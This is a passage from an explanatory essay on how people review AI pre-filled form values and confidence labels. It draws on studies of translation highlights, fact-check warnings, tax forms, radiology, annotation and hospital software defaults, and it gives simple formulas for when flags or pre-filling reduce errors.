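- highlights from a model trained to find translation errors
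- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty.

The researchers planted 13 serious errors in the translations, such as swapped numbers and a missing "no". Translators without highlights fixed 44% of them, and translators with highlights fixed 60% to 63%, depending on the kind of highlight.

Whether the highlights covered the planted errors seemed to matter little. The uncertainty highlights covered all of them and the trained model's highlights covered only 62%, but both groups of translators fixed 60%. Perhaps the highlights made people more careful in general, rather than leading them to neglect the unmarked text.

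Three of the planted errors had no highlight from the trained model in either language. One was added text. All six translators working without highlights fixed it, but only three of the six who had that model's highlights did. The other two errors were wrong acronyms. One of six translators fixed the first without highlights, and two of six fixed it with them. For the second, the reported rates were 0% without highlights and 25% with them, apparently averaged with another acronym in the same passage. These samples are far too small to support any conclusion.

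The translators' ordinary edits give more data, but the results for the two languages are opposite. The table shows how much of the unhighlighted text in social media posts the translators changed, with ranges covering the three kinds of highlight.

| Language | Translators with highlights | Translators without highlights, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 7–11% | 15–17% |
| Italian | 13–18% | 4–7% |

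Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part. Another possible explanation is the small sample of three translators per language. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed 5% of all the text and the Dutch translators changed 14%. If those three Italians happened to edit unusually little, any other group would seem thorough by comparison. Edit rates also don't measure how many errors were corrected, and leaving unhighlighted text alone is the right choice when nothing is wrong with it.

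Some translators who noticed errors that the highlights had missed began to ignore the highlights and check every sentence. Noticing one unflagged error can therefore make a user look harder for others, but the highlights then no longer save any work.

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty code written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and ten minutes to fix each piece. The edited code passed 38.3% of the tests for the piece with no highlights, 30.0% for the piece with highlights on the tokens Codex had considered least likely, and 50.0% for the piece with highlights on the tokens other programmers had most often changed. These differences were not statistically significant.

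The highlights based on other programmers' edits attracted attention. People left 35% of those tokens unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlights.

The programmers seem to have edited the unhighlighted code about as much as they would have without highlights. They left 87.1% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. In code with no highlights, they left 79.3% unchanged, but that figure includes the tokens most in need of editing. Excluding those tokens, the figure is about 87%, judging from the published averages.

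One of the three tasks also contained an error that the edit-based highlights didn't mark. Deleting a single highlighted "0" was enough to pass every test the programmers could run, but the code would still fail in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights left this bug in, as did three of the ten with the other highlights and two of the eleven with none. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were tiny, but it shows no sign of a large effect from the highlights.

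A mammography study offers stronger support for the worry about unmarked errors. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers judge 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, using software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had got wrong. Another 19 readers judged the same mammograms without the software and recognised more of the cancers it had failed to mark.

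The researchers recruited the second group later, to help explain the first group's results, and did not assign readers to the groups at random. Some of the gap could come from differences between the readers. But the readers were professionals doing a familiar task, so experience alone evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice what the software misses.

### Attention and implied approval

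Marking doubtful values could make people miss errors in the unmarked ones by drawing attention away from them. A clerk who has two minutes for a form and spends most of that time on the marked fields has little left for the others. This can happen even if the clerk knows that some of the unmarked values are wrong.

People may also take the absence of a warning as a sign of approval. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. They attribute the effect to readers being unable to tell whether a headline without a warning has passed a check or was never checked.

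Some increase in belief is reasonable. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability $p$ of being true, and that a false headline gets a warning with probability $c$. If true headlines never get one, then by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no warning})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

If half of all headlines are true and three quarters of the false ones carry warnings, a headline without a warning has an 80% chance of being true. The reader is right to trust it more than before, but one in five of these headlines is still false. Likewise, a value without a warning on the example form is right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the form as a whole. Users who treat these values as certain would accept the 5% that are wrong.

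In their first study, with 5,271 people, Pennycook and colleagues put "disputed" tags on half of the false headlines. The average accuracy rating of the untagged false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1. That effect is tiny, but the tags only lowered the average rating of the tagged headlines to 0.187.

The second study used a much more prominent warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw no stamps, another saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones.

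| Stamps shown | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When the only stamp was "FALSE", 38.3% of people said afterwards they thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. When "TRUE" stamps were added, only 16.0% thought so, and the extra willingness to share unstamped false headlines disappeared. This is good evidence that implied approval caused at least part of the effect, because "TRUE" stamps make it clearer what a missing stamp means, even though they add to the marks competing for attention.

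Sharing a headline differs greatly from checking an invoice, and people in these studies had no source document to compare the headline with. The remedy also doesn't carry over directly to confidence labels, because a "TRUE" stamp meant that a fact-checker had examined the story, whereas a "confident" label usually means only that a score was high. To get the same benefit, a form would have to distinguish verified values from those the system simply didn't flag. For example, it could mark a postcode that matches an official address record as "matched to record" and leave that mark off a surname that only the model has read.

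### Rare errors are harder to spot

Good labels also make errors rarer among unmarked values, which can make the remaining errors harder to notice. On the example form, only one in 20 unmarked values is wrong, so someone who checks them may start to expect the next one to be right.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images for particular objects. People missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Similarly, when errors without a warning are rare, even a user who intends to check every field could miss them.

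The tendency to miss rare errors may be weaker on a form, because users can usually return to a field before submitting. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many misses of rare targets came from answering "nothing there" too quickly, and that people made far fewer of them when they could change their answer. Form users would still need some reason to go back to a field.

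### When flags do more harm than good

Whether flags reduce the total number of missed errors depends on how many errors they cover. Suppose users of the example form catch half of its 12 errors without labels. With labels, they catch 90% of the flagged errors but only 25% of the unflagged ones. These rates are invented for illustration.

| Labels | Flagged errors missed | Unflagged errors missed | Errors left |
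|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 of 12 | 6 |
| Flags on 8 errors | 0.8 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 3.8 |
| Flags on 4 errors | 0.4 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6.4 |

The labels in the second row help a good deal, although about four fifths of the errors that remain carry no warning. Users respond to the labels in the last row in exactly the same way, but those labels do harm because the system flags too few of the errors.

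Let $g$ be the rise in the catch rate for flagged errors, $l$ the fall for unflagged ones, and $f$ the share of errors that the system flags. Labels reduce the number of errors left when:

$$fg>(1-f)\,l\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad f>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

In this example, $g$ is 40 points and $l$ is 25, so the system has to flag more than 38% of the errors. In Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment, both were about 11 points, so the system would have had to flag more than half. The catch rates imply that it visibly underlined about 62% of the errors, which is why people did only slightly better overall. Pennycook and colleagues similarly estimate that fact-checking warnings will increase belief in false news and its spread if fewer than about a third of false headlines carry them.

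Some current systems may well fall short of these levels. In Sánchez's audit, only four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 wrong answers from the full folder (15%) had a confidence below 90. If a form flagged the same share of its errors, users with the illustrative catch rates would miss 7.8 errors instead of 6. The 15% is approximate because the audit contained grading mistakes.

The formula counts every error equally and leaves out the time users spend. If labels let a clerk finish in half the time, an employer might accept a few more errors. But if the unflagged errors are in bank account numbers and the flagged ones are in optional comments, the labels could do serious harm even while reducing the total number of errors.

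### Alarms that show degrees of certainty

Raising the threshold for "confident" flags more of the errors, but it also flags more correct values. Users may then stop responding to the flags, and the 90% catch rate in the example would fall. Designers of alarms face the same problem. An alarm that almost never misses a danger usually produces many false alarms, so operators either ignore it or spend much of their time checking it.

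An alarm can also show how certain it is, for instance with one signal for a possible problem and another for a likely one. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared such graded alarms with ordinary on-off alarms. Participants had to respond to alerts while doing another task, and some could check an alert against the underlying data.

People trusted the graded alarms more than the on-off alarms, followed them more often and did better on both tasks with them. Being able to check alerts helped people respond correctly with either kind of alarm, but checking hurt their performance on the other task only when the alarms were on-off. Presumably the grades helped them decide which alerts were worth checking.

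For a form, this suggests using a middle label such as "probably right, worth a glance". The system could then mark more of its errors without requiring users to check every marked field equally closely. But these results are about how people respond to alerts, and they don't show that graded alerts make anyone more watchful when there is no alert. Vertanen and Kristensson's underlining was also graded, and it could not help with words the software was wrongly sure of.

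### Reviewing only the least confident values

Pre-labelling projects often have too many values for people to check them all. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which a model read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from Norway's 1950 census, and people reviewed only about 90,000 of them.

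Of the codes selected for review, 82,177 had a confidence below 65%. Another 16,156 had cleared that threshold but were nonsensical, absent from the official list of occupations or absent from the model's training data. Checking for such codes can catch errors that confidence scores miss, because a code such as "t4b" is impossible whatever its confidence score.

Seven reviewers compared each code with its image and corrected 62.8% of the codes, about 56,500, which was an efficient use of their time. Because they saw only doubtful codes, they had no unmarked values to neglect and no reason to expect the next code to be right.

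Nobody reviewed the codes the model accepted. If the model's reported accuracy of 97% applies to those codes, about 66,000 of them are wrong, which is more than the review corrected. On the example form, reviewing only the flagged fields would leave 4.8 errors if reviewers caught 90% of the errors in those fields. If users also caught a quarter of the errors in the unflagged fields, 3.8 would remain.

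The accepted errors may also fall mainly on rare occupations. Among the codes that people reviewed, the model did worst on the rarest ones and got some of them wrong every time. It often chose a code that looked similar, such as 224 for 324. If it also made these mistakes with high confidence, some small occupations would look even smaller in the finished data. Pedersen and colleagues propose checking for this by reviewing a random 3% of the high-confidence images, but had not done so.

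### Sampling the accepted values

Checking a random sample of accepted values shows how many errors the labels miss. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) used such a sample while transcribing old French medical directories. Two AI models read each page. The system accepted a value if they agreed, and a person settled the disagreements. Yi then ran two such systems with different models, compared their results and had a final reviewer resolve any remaining conflicts.

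The case for accepting agreed values is that two models rarely make the same mistake. If their error rates are $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ and their mistakes are independent, then:

$$P(\text{both wrong in the same way})\le\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$$

If two systems with error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% made mistakes independently, they would agree on a wrong answer at most 0.4% of the time. But their mistakes are not independent when the page is misleading. In a test on one page, both models in the first system read "Taibout" as "Taitbout" because a hyphen at a line break looked like a faded letter. The models in the second system disagreed with each other, and the person who resolved the disagreement also chose "Taitbout". The two systems then agreed, so the error reached the final data without warning.

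To estimate how often this happened in the full set of 13,595 fields, Yi had people check one randomly chosen accepted field from each of 60 columns. They found no errors, but if 5% of the accepted fields were wrong, a sample of 60 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a sample of $n$ values with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 values without an error to show that the rate is probably below 1%.

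Sampling corrects only the errors in the sample. Its main use is to provide feedback that users of a form rarely get. If an update raised the number of unflagged errors on the example form from 4 to 12, a sample of 60 confident values from many such forms would contain about nine errors instead of three. The developer could then raise the threshold before the errors caused much damage.

The person who checks the sample should read the source before seeing the system's value. Otherwise they may repeat its mistake, which would make the labels look better than they are. Rare or risky field types also need separate samples, because a few hundred values drawn from all the forms might include only a handful of handwritten ones.

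## What do people do with a pre-filled value that is wrong?

Many people leave the wrong value in place. In a British experiment with tax forms, nearly a third of people given an income figure that was too high submitted it unchanged, although doing so cost them money. In a larger experiment with figures from company reports, people caught 82% of errors in the digits but 31% of the errors they could recognise only by knowing the reporting rules.

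Most of this evidence comes from forms and tasks without confidence labels, so it can't show how much a label would help. It is most relevant to unmarked errors on a form that marks only doubtful fields, because those errors look like any other pre-filled value.

### A wrong income on a tax form

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017), 554 working people in the UK filed a return for an invented taxpayer. The taxpayer's profile listed two payments from self-employment, 25,200 and 27,100 units of play money, and some property income and expenses. Participants paid 40% tax on what they declared and kept the rest, which was converted to cash at 50p per 1,000 units. The chance of an audit was never more than 10%, and anyone caught underdeclaring paid the missing tax plus a fine of half that amount. Participants could therefore earn more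 on average by underdeclaring, as taxpayers often can in real life.

One version of the form was blank. Three others had the self-employment income pre-filled correctly, too high (one payment counted twice) or too low (one payment missing). These forms also listed the payments behind the figure, so anyone who compared the list with the profile could find any mistake.

On the blank form, 75% of people entered the right self-employment income, and 99% submitted the right figure when it was already filled in. The increase doesn't show that people checked the figure, since someone who never looked at it would also have submitted the right one. Overall honesty hardly changed. The share of people whose declarations were correct in total rose from about two thirds to 73%, which could be chance.

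The form with the inflated income is the best test of inertia, because self-interest should have made people correct it. In that group, 35 people (40%) declared too much, and 28 of them had left the pre-filled figure unchanged. This cost them about £5 each in extra tax, when average earnings in the experiment were about £30. They spent an average of 139 seconds on the form, about as long as people who honestly filed the correct pre-filled version. The seven who changed the figure but still declared too much took 274 seconds. The 28 probably handled the form much as they would have if the figure had been correct.

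When the pre-filled income was too low, people who were too lazy to correct it and people who wanted to cheat both ended up underdeclaring. Of the 43 people who underdeclared, 27 had left the figure alone. Fonseca and Grimshaw count 15 of these (35% of the 43) as passive, because they were honest everywhere else on the form. The other 12 also cheated in other fields, and the remaining 16 had changed the pre-filled figure. By that count, 28 of the 43 underdeclared deliberately.

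Even on the blank form, 28% of people underdeclared. The published estimates imply that slightly more than half of the people with the low figure did so, a rise of roughly 24 percentage points. The 15 passive people account for about 18 of those points, so inertia may explain most of the increase, though only a minority of the total. Inertia also fits the finding that almost the same number of people left the wrong figure in place when it cost them money (28) as when it saved them money (27).

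These estimates are rough because each group had only about 80 people. "Passive" is also a guess about motives, since someone could notice the missing payment and decide that the mistake was the tax office's problem. People tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act, and a pre-filled figure lets them underdeclare without typing anything false.

People are similarly reluctant to change pre-filled values on real tax returns. Fonseca and Grimshaw describe a study by Kotakorpi and Laamanen of Finnish returns from 1995 to 2004, when the tax authority was introducing pre-filled forms. Many people accepted the form as they received it. Those with pre-filled returns were more likely to report the items the authority had filled in, and less likely to claim deductions it had left blank. Nobody audited the returns for the study, so it can't show how many of the accepted values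 were wrong. But it suggests that people may overlook a blank field when the fields around it are full.

### Locks and warnings

The other three versions of the British form also started with the income that was too low. One locked the field, so people had to tick a box before editing it and again to confirm the change. Another always showed a message saying that most people in the same circumstances declared more than 40,000 and that lower values were more likely to be audited. The last showed this message only when someone declared less than 40,000.

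| Self-employment income on the form | People who declared the right total | Average amount declared |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 |
| Correct | 73% | 61,936 |
| Too high | 39% | 67,711 |
| Too low | 46% | 49,456 |
| Too low, field locked | 30% | 44,547 |
| Too low, permanent message | 46% | 52,190 |
| Too low, message after a low entry | 57% | 55,660 |

(The percentages follow from the published regression estimates and leave out one expense that the researchers couldn't verify.)

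The lock made things worse, perhaps because people took it as a sign that the figure was official or because the extra clicks deterred them from changing it. The permanent message had no detectable effect on the average amount declared or the share of people who got the total right. The message that appeared after a low entry significantly raised the average amount, but the increase in the share who got the total right could be chance.

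That last result gives some support to warnings that respond to a particular entry. But the message also threatened an audit, so it may have frightened people who were cheating without alerting anyone who had overlooked the mistake. Fonseca and Grimshaw can't tell which happened. They also chose the 40,000 cut-off knowing that the true income was 52,300, and a real form would rarely have the true figure to work from.

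### Errors that people can't see

Mistakes are awkward to study in tax because some people want the wrong answer. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had no such motive. The researchers showed 2,784 Americans tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and people had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the values themselves, copying the kinds of mistake language models had made on the same task.

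Each participant checked ten tables. The first three values were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct.

How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

- When the digits were wrong, for instance because two of them were confused, people caught 82% of the errors.
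- When the number came from the wrong cell of the table, such as the previous year's column, they caught about 77%.
- When the number was in the table but broke the rules for what counted, they caught 31%.

People could see the rules in a tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but they had to understand them and think to apply them, which takes more than comparing two numbers. There were only ten tables, so one confusing table could explain much of the difference between types of error, although the gap between 31% and 77% is large.

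People can also reject a correct value because they don't know enough. The pre-filled value in a table from BlackBerry was correct, but it looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of people accepted it. Telling users to be more careful wouldn't have helped much, since careful users may have been the most likely to reject it.

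Suppose that 8 of the 12 errors on the example form are wrong digits and 4 break a rule. At these catch rates, a user who checked every field would miss, on average, 1.4 of the wrong digits and 2.8 of the rule violations. Two thirds of the errors left in the submitted form would therefore be ones the user probably didn't know enough to recognize.

Confidence labels may not help with such errors either. If a system copies a clearly printed number from the page but that number is the wrong one to report, every digit may still have a high probability. A score based on how well the system read the page would then mark the value "confident", so the label would not alert a user who had missed the error.

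Some errors can't be seen on the form. *OmniFill* (Aveni, Fox and Hartmann, 2023) tested a browser tool that used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, to suggest values for web forms. Its 18 users visited school websites, selected useful passages and let the tool suggest entries for a contact form. One field asked which grades the school taught. When a website didn't give this information, some users were reluctant to guess. The tool guessed more readily, and it gave 15 of the 18 users at least one value that had no support in the text they had collected.

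Only one person explicitly rejected such a value, having selected so little text that they could see at a glance that the grades weren't in it. The others had selected long passages, often without reading them closely, and would have had to search them to discover that the value was a guess. Most of the guesses were correct, so accepting them was reasonable. But some people accepted guesses from the tool that they had been unwilling to make themselves, and the form didn't mark these values as guesses.

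A missing value can be even harder to notice than a wrong one. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from conversations, reports that omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians to find. A doctor can see a wrong dose in the draft and question it, but if the draft leaves out an allergy, the doctor has to remember that the patient mentioned one.

### The effort of correcting a value

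Leaving a pre-filled value alone takes no effort, but changing it means finding and entering the right one. Beck and colleagues tested this by having half of their participants only mark a value as incorrect, while the others also had to type the correct one.

People who had to type the correct value rejected fewer values, both wrong and right. They missed more errors, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, accuracy was about the same in both groups. The paper's abstract covers only the harm, saying that required corrections made people less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

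The paper attributes the extra missed errors to people saving themselves work, which seems plausible. The drop in overcorrection probably has a different cause. Someone who doubts a value but has to find a better one may search the table, find none and realise that the original was right. If so, requiring a replacement keeps some people from correcting wrong values and others from changing right ones.

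Which effect matters more depends on how many of the values are wrong. Let $u$ be the undercorrection rate and $o$ the overcorrection rate. On the seven tables that counted, and on the example form, the expected number of wrong answers is:

$$\text{tables: } 4u+3o\qquad\qquad\text{form: } 12u+88o$$

If requiring corrections raises $u$ by 3 points and lowers $o$ by 4, the two changes cancel out on the tables. On the form, they would leave about 0.4 more of the original errors in place but prevent about 3.5 new ones. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because people who see mostly right values are unlikely to reject so many of them. Missing an error may also do more harm than changing a right value to a wrong one. Still, this experiment gives little reason to think that asking for the right value makes forms worse, and most forms have to ask for it anyway.

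When the pre-filled text is long, checking it for errors also takes effort. Many hospitals have tried software that drafts doctors' replies to patients' messages. In 2024, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported that 58% of such drafts by GPT-4 were acceptable without editing, while 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. A doctor who sent every draft without reading it would therefore send about one unsafe message in 14, and would have to read all 14 to catch it.

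So far, doctors don't seem to be sending AI-drafted replies to patients without checking them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI drafts. In pilots at working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt the drafts lightened their work.

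More recent research suggests that doctors may spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would have spent writing the message. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, in which researchers compared AI drafts with real replies.

These figures measure how good the drafts are and how much editing they need, not how many dangerous sentences remain after a doctor has edited them. A doctor who shortens a message and softens its tone hasn't necessarily checked its medical advice. I would also be wary of assuming that people edit pre-filled forms as often. A doctor who dislikes a draft can delete it and write two sentences, but someone with 100 pre-filled fields is much less likely to clear them all and start again.

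### A value as a recommendation

People may also keep a value because they think whoever filled it in knew better, which is often sensible. A tax office has records from employers and banks, and a taxpayer who finds the rules confusing may have good reason to trust its figure over their own. Fonseca and Grimshaw point out that their experiment can't separate this trust from inertia, because both leave the field unchanged.

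If people treat a value as a recommendation, their opinion of its source should affect how often they accept it. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of their participants a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who were more favourable to it. The sceptics also rejected more correct values, but they were more accurate overall. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

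This result is not a reason for employers to hire sceptics to check forms, because more than half of the values that counted were wrong, so a general habit of rejecting values helped. By the formulas above, for each percentage point that a sceptic's overcorrection rate was higher, their undercorrection rate had to be at least three quarters of a point lower for them to do better on the tables. On the example form, where 88 values are right, it would have to be more than seven points lower. Sceptics would be useful on any form if they could tell right values from wrong ones, but merely rejecting more values would spoil a lot of good data.

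People's existing attitudes mattered more than what they saw at the start of the task. Participants whose first three values were all wrong later performed about as well as those whose first three were all right, with no meaningful difference in either kind of mistake. They may have judged each table separately, or many may not have realised the first three values were wrong, since nobody told them.

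Half of the participants were offered a 75p bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus was small and few people could win it, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a larger reward or a real penalty.

Users can also read a blank field as a recommendation. One OmniFill user couldn't find the name of a school's principal and selected an assistant principal's name for the tool to use. When the tool left the "Principal" field empty, the user took this as a sign that the information wasn't available and moved on to the next school. The tool was right not to enter the assistant principal's name, but it had only the text the user had selected, so the blank field didn't show whether the principal's name was elsewhere on the website.

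Users sometimes accept a wrong suggestion even when they have already shown that they know better. In another task, two people let the tool copy a phone number into a second field that should have stayed blank. One said, "Oh, yeah, sure. Why not?" Both had handled the same situation correctly earlier.

### Anchoring

A pre-filled value can also influence people who are trying to make up their own minds. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a person's judgment stays too close to the first answer they see. Unlike someone who defers to a recommendation, an anchored person may believe they reached their own conclusion.

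*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 ratings were right, to make the system look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
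|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings much better than the others, but they still rated fewer than half of those images correctly. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm, because right ratings presumably helped people and raised the first column. The experiment also doesn't show whether people were anchored by the AI's rating or deferred to it. A junior radiologist who thinks the AI is probably better at this may go along with its rating even though the image looks no different to them.

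*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of pre-filling itself. Annotators read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a line of text, one as a line of text that named AI as the source, and one already highlighted in the form. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

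| What the annotators saw | Chosen by at least 3 of 5 | Chosen by at least 4 of 5 | Chosen by all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Suggestions (range across the three formats) | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

Seeing the suggestions in any format had a large effect. Unanimous agreement was highest, at 38%, when the labels were highlighted in advance, compared with 8% when there were no suggestions. The paper's significance test appears to compare these two figures, so the evidence that pre-filling has a stronger effect than showing suggestions as text is weaker.

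The rate of unanimous agreement also exaggerates how much each person changed. If five people each independently had a 60% chance of choosing a label, all five would choose it about 8% of the time. If each had an 82% chance, all five would choose it about 37% of the time, so a moderate shift in individual behaviour can look like a nearly fivefold increase. Real labels vary far more than this example allows.

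If highlighted labels do get more agreement, one likely reason is effort, since a highlighted label stays unless someone removes it, while a label in a line of text has no effect until someone selects it. It's probably not that people find highlighted labels more convincing, because annotators rated the suggestions as about equally helpful in all three formats. People took 66 seconds per excerpt with highlighted labels and 54 without suggestions, though those with suggestions also had to answer an extra question about them.

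These themes are a matter of interpretation, so more agreement with GPT-4 isn't necessarily more error, but it can still change the conclusions someone draws from the data. Without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was among the rarest reasons for getting vaccinated, appearing in 4 of 200 excerpts. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels as text, it appeared in 19. The agreement also made the model look better than it was. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the right labels it found, was 0.47 when measured against people who had worked alone and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. A company that uses its customers' submitted forms to measure the accuracy of its pre-filled values will have the same problem.

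People don't always accept suggestions. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style videos and labelled each one, including whether it was normal or abnormal. In half of the 180 sessions, a model had already divided the video into labelled segments. The volunteers left 24% of these segments unchanged. They moved the start or end of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57%. They still finished 23% faster than when they worked from scratch.

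The volunteers adjusted the model's account of what happened in the video, but none of them removed an event by deleting its segment. Their edits may therefore show less independence than they seem to. As Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge, people can edit a suggestion heavily and still be anchored to its overall structure.

The task also partly explains the high rate of editing. Moving a segment's boundary by a second counts as a change, and the average adjustment was only a little over a second at each end. Users have little reason to make such small adjustments to a date of birth. The closest equivalent on a form is probably a free-text field, where a user might tidy the wording of a complaint summary without checking whether it describes the right complaint.

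### Wrong defaults in hospitals

Hospital software pre-filled values long before language models existed. A record system might enter the usual dose of a painkiller after an operation, the next scheduled time for a drug, or the date a prescription stops. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analysed 324 reports of errors and unsafe conditions related to such defaults. The most common problems were a wrong time (200 reports) and a wrong dose (71).

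In 314 of the reports an error occurred but did no harm. Six described unsafe conditions, and four described temporary harm:

- A patient received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted a default dose that was higher than intended.
- Another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous one.
- A third developed a high temperature after a default stop date cancelled an antibiotic.
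- A fourth had rising sodium levels because a default note said that respiratory therapists would give a drug. The nurses therefore didn't give it, and neither did the therapists.

In the last case, a wrong default misled nurses who hadn't filled in the form. They had no obvious reason to suspect that nobody had chosen the form's wording for this patient.

The source of the wrong value could be identified in 168 of the reports. In 128 of them, someone had failed to change a default. In another 19, the software had overwritten a value someone had entered, and in 16 it had filled in a field someone had left blank. Careful checking may not prevent the last two kinds of error, because the wrong value can appear after the user has finished with the field. The Authority advised hospitals to consider whether their software lets people easily tell which values came from a user and which from the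 system.

None of this shows how often people miss a wrong default. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports from 2004 to 2013, selected the 487 that contained the word "default", and kept the 324 that were relevant. Nobody knows how many wrong defaults hospital staff corrected without reporting them, or how many they never noticed. The figure of 314 harmless errors is also a little less comforting because an error has to be discovered before anyone can report it.

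### When the user was part of the conversation

Reviewers do much better when they know what the form should contain. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors had usually been in the room with the patient and could compare the draft with what they remembered.

They also seem to check the details that matter. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected details that could change a note's medical meaning, such as names, drug doses and test details. They also spent effort rearranging paragraphs and deleting repetition, which may take attention away from the facts, although the study doesn't test that.

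Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 people at a Chinese power company's call centre, where an AI system transcribes each call and fills in the form that staff use to record it. Staff found the transcripts useful for recalling addresses and numbers that a customer had said too quickly. But they had to correct or delete most of what the system entered in the forms, and one team leader warned that accepting its default suggestions would lead to many errors.

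The address field was a particular problem because the system uses the address to fill in the power supply unit, which affects who gets the job. An employee who overlooks a wrong address may submit two wrong values, and the second will look consistent with the first. To correct the address, employees also had to go back through the pop-up window that had produced it. The team leader said that typing a short description from scratch could be quicker than editing the system's version.

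Thirteen interviews can't show how many errors the staff missed, and people may exaggerate to a researcher how carefully they check. But it's plausible that the staff were vigilant, because they had just spoken to the customer and saw the system make mistakes all day.

A more accurate system would remove the second of those advantages. In audits of Hippocratic AI's voice agent, Mukherjee and colleagues found that only about one call in 200 had a wrong field. Someone who reviewed 40 such calls a day would encounter an error about once a week.

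## Should a form show a doubtful value, flag it or leave the field blank?

A form should leave a field blank when people would make fewer errors typing the value themselves than they would leave uncorrected in the system's version. With plausible numbers, the example form should pre-fill the high-confidence fields and leave the doubtful ones blank. But modest changes to those numbers reverse the answer, and a blank field among filled ones can mislead people.

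### Counting the errors

Let $p$ be the chance that the system's value is right, $d$ the chance that the user catches a wrong value and corrects it, and $f$ the chance that the user spoils a right one. A pre-filled field can end up wrong in two ways. Either the value was wrong and the user didn't correct it, which has a probability of $(1-p)(1-d)$, or it was right and the user spoiled it, which has a probability of $pf$. If $e$ is the user's error rate when typing into an empty field, pre-filling leaves fewer errors when:

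$$(1-p)(1-d)+pf<e$$

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Field | $p$ | $d$ | $f$ | Errors if pre-filled | Errors if blank ($e$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 50% | 1% | 3.45% | 5% |
| Doubtful | 60% | 80% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Doubtful, with a very effective flag | 60% | 92% | 1% | 3.8% | 5% |
| Doubtful and hard to type correctly | 60% | 80% | 5% | 11% | 15% |

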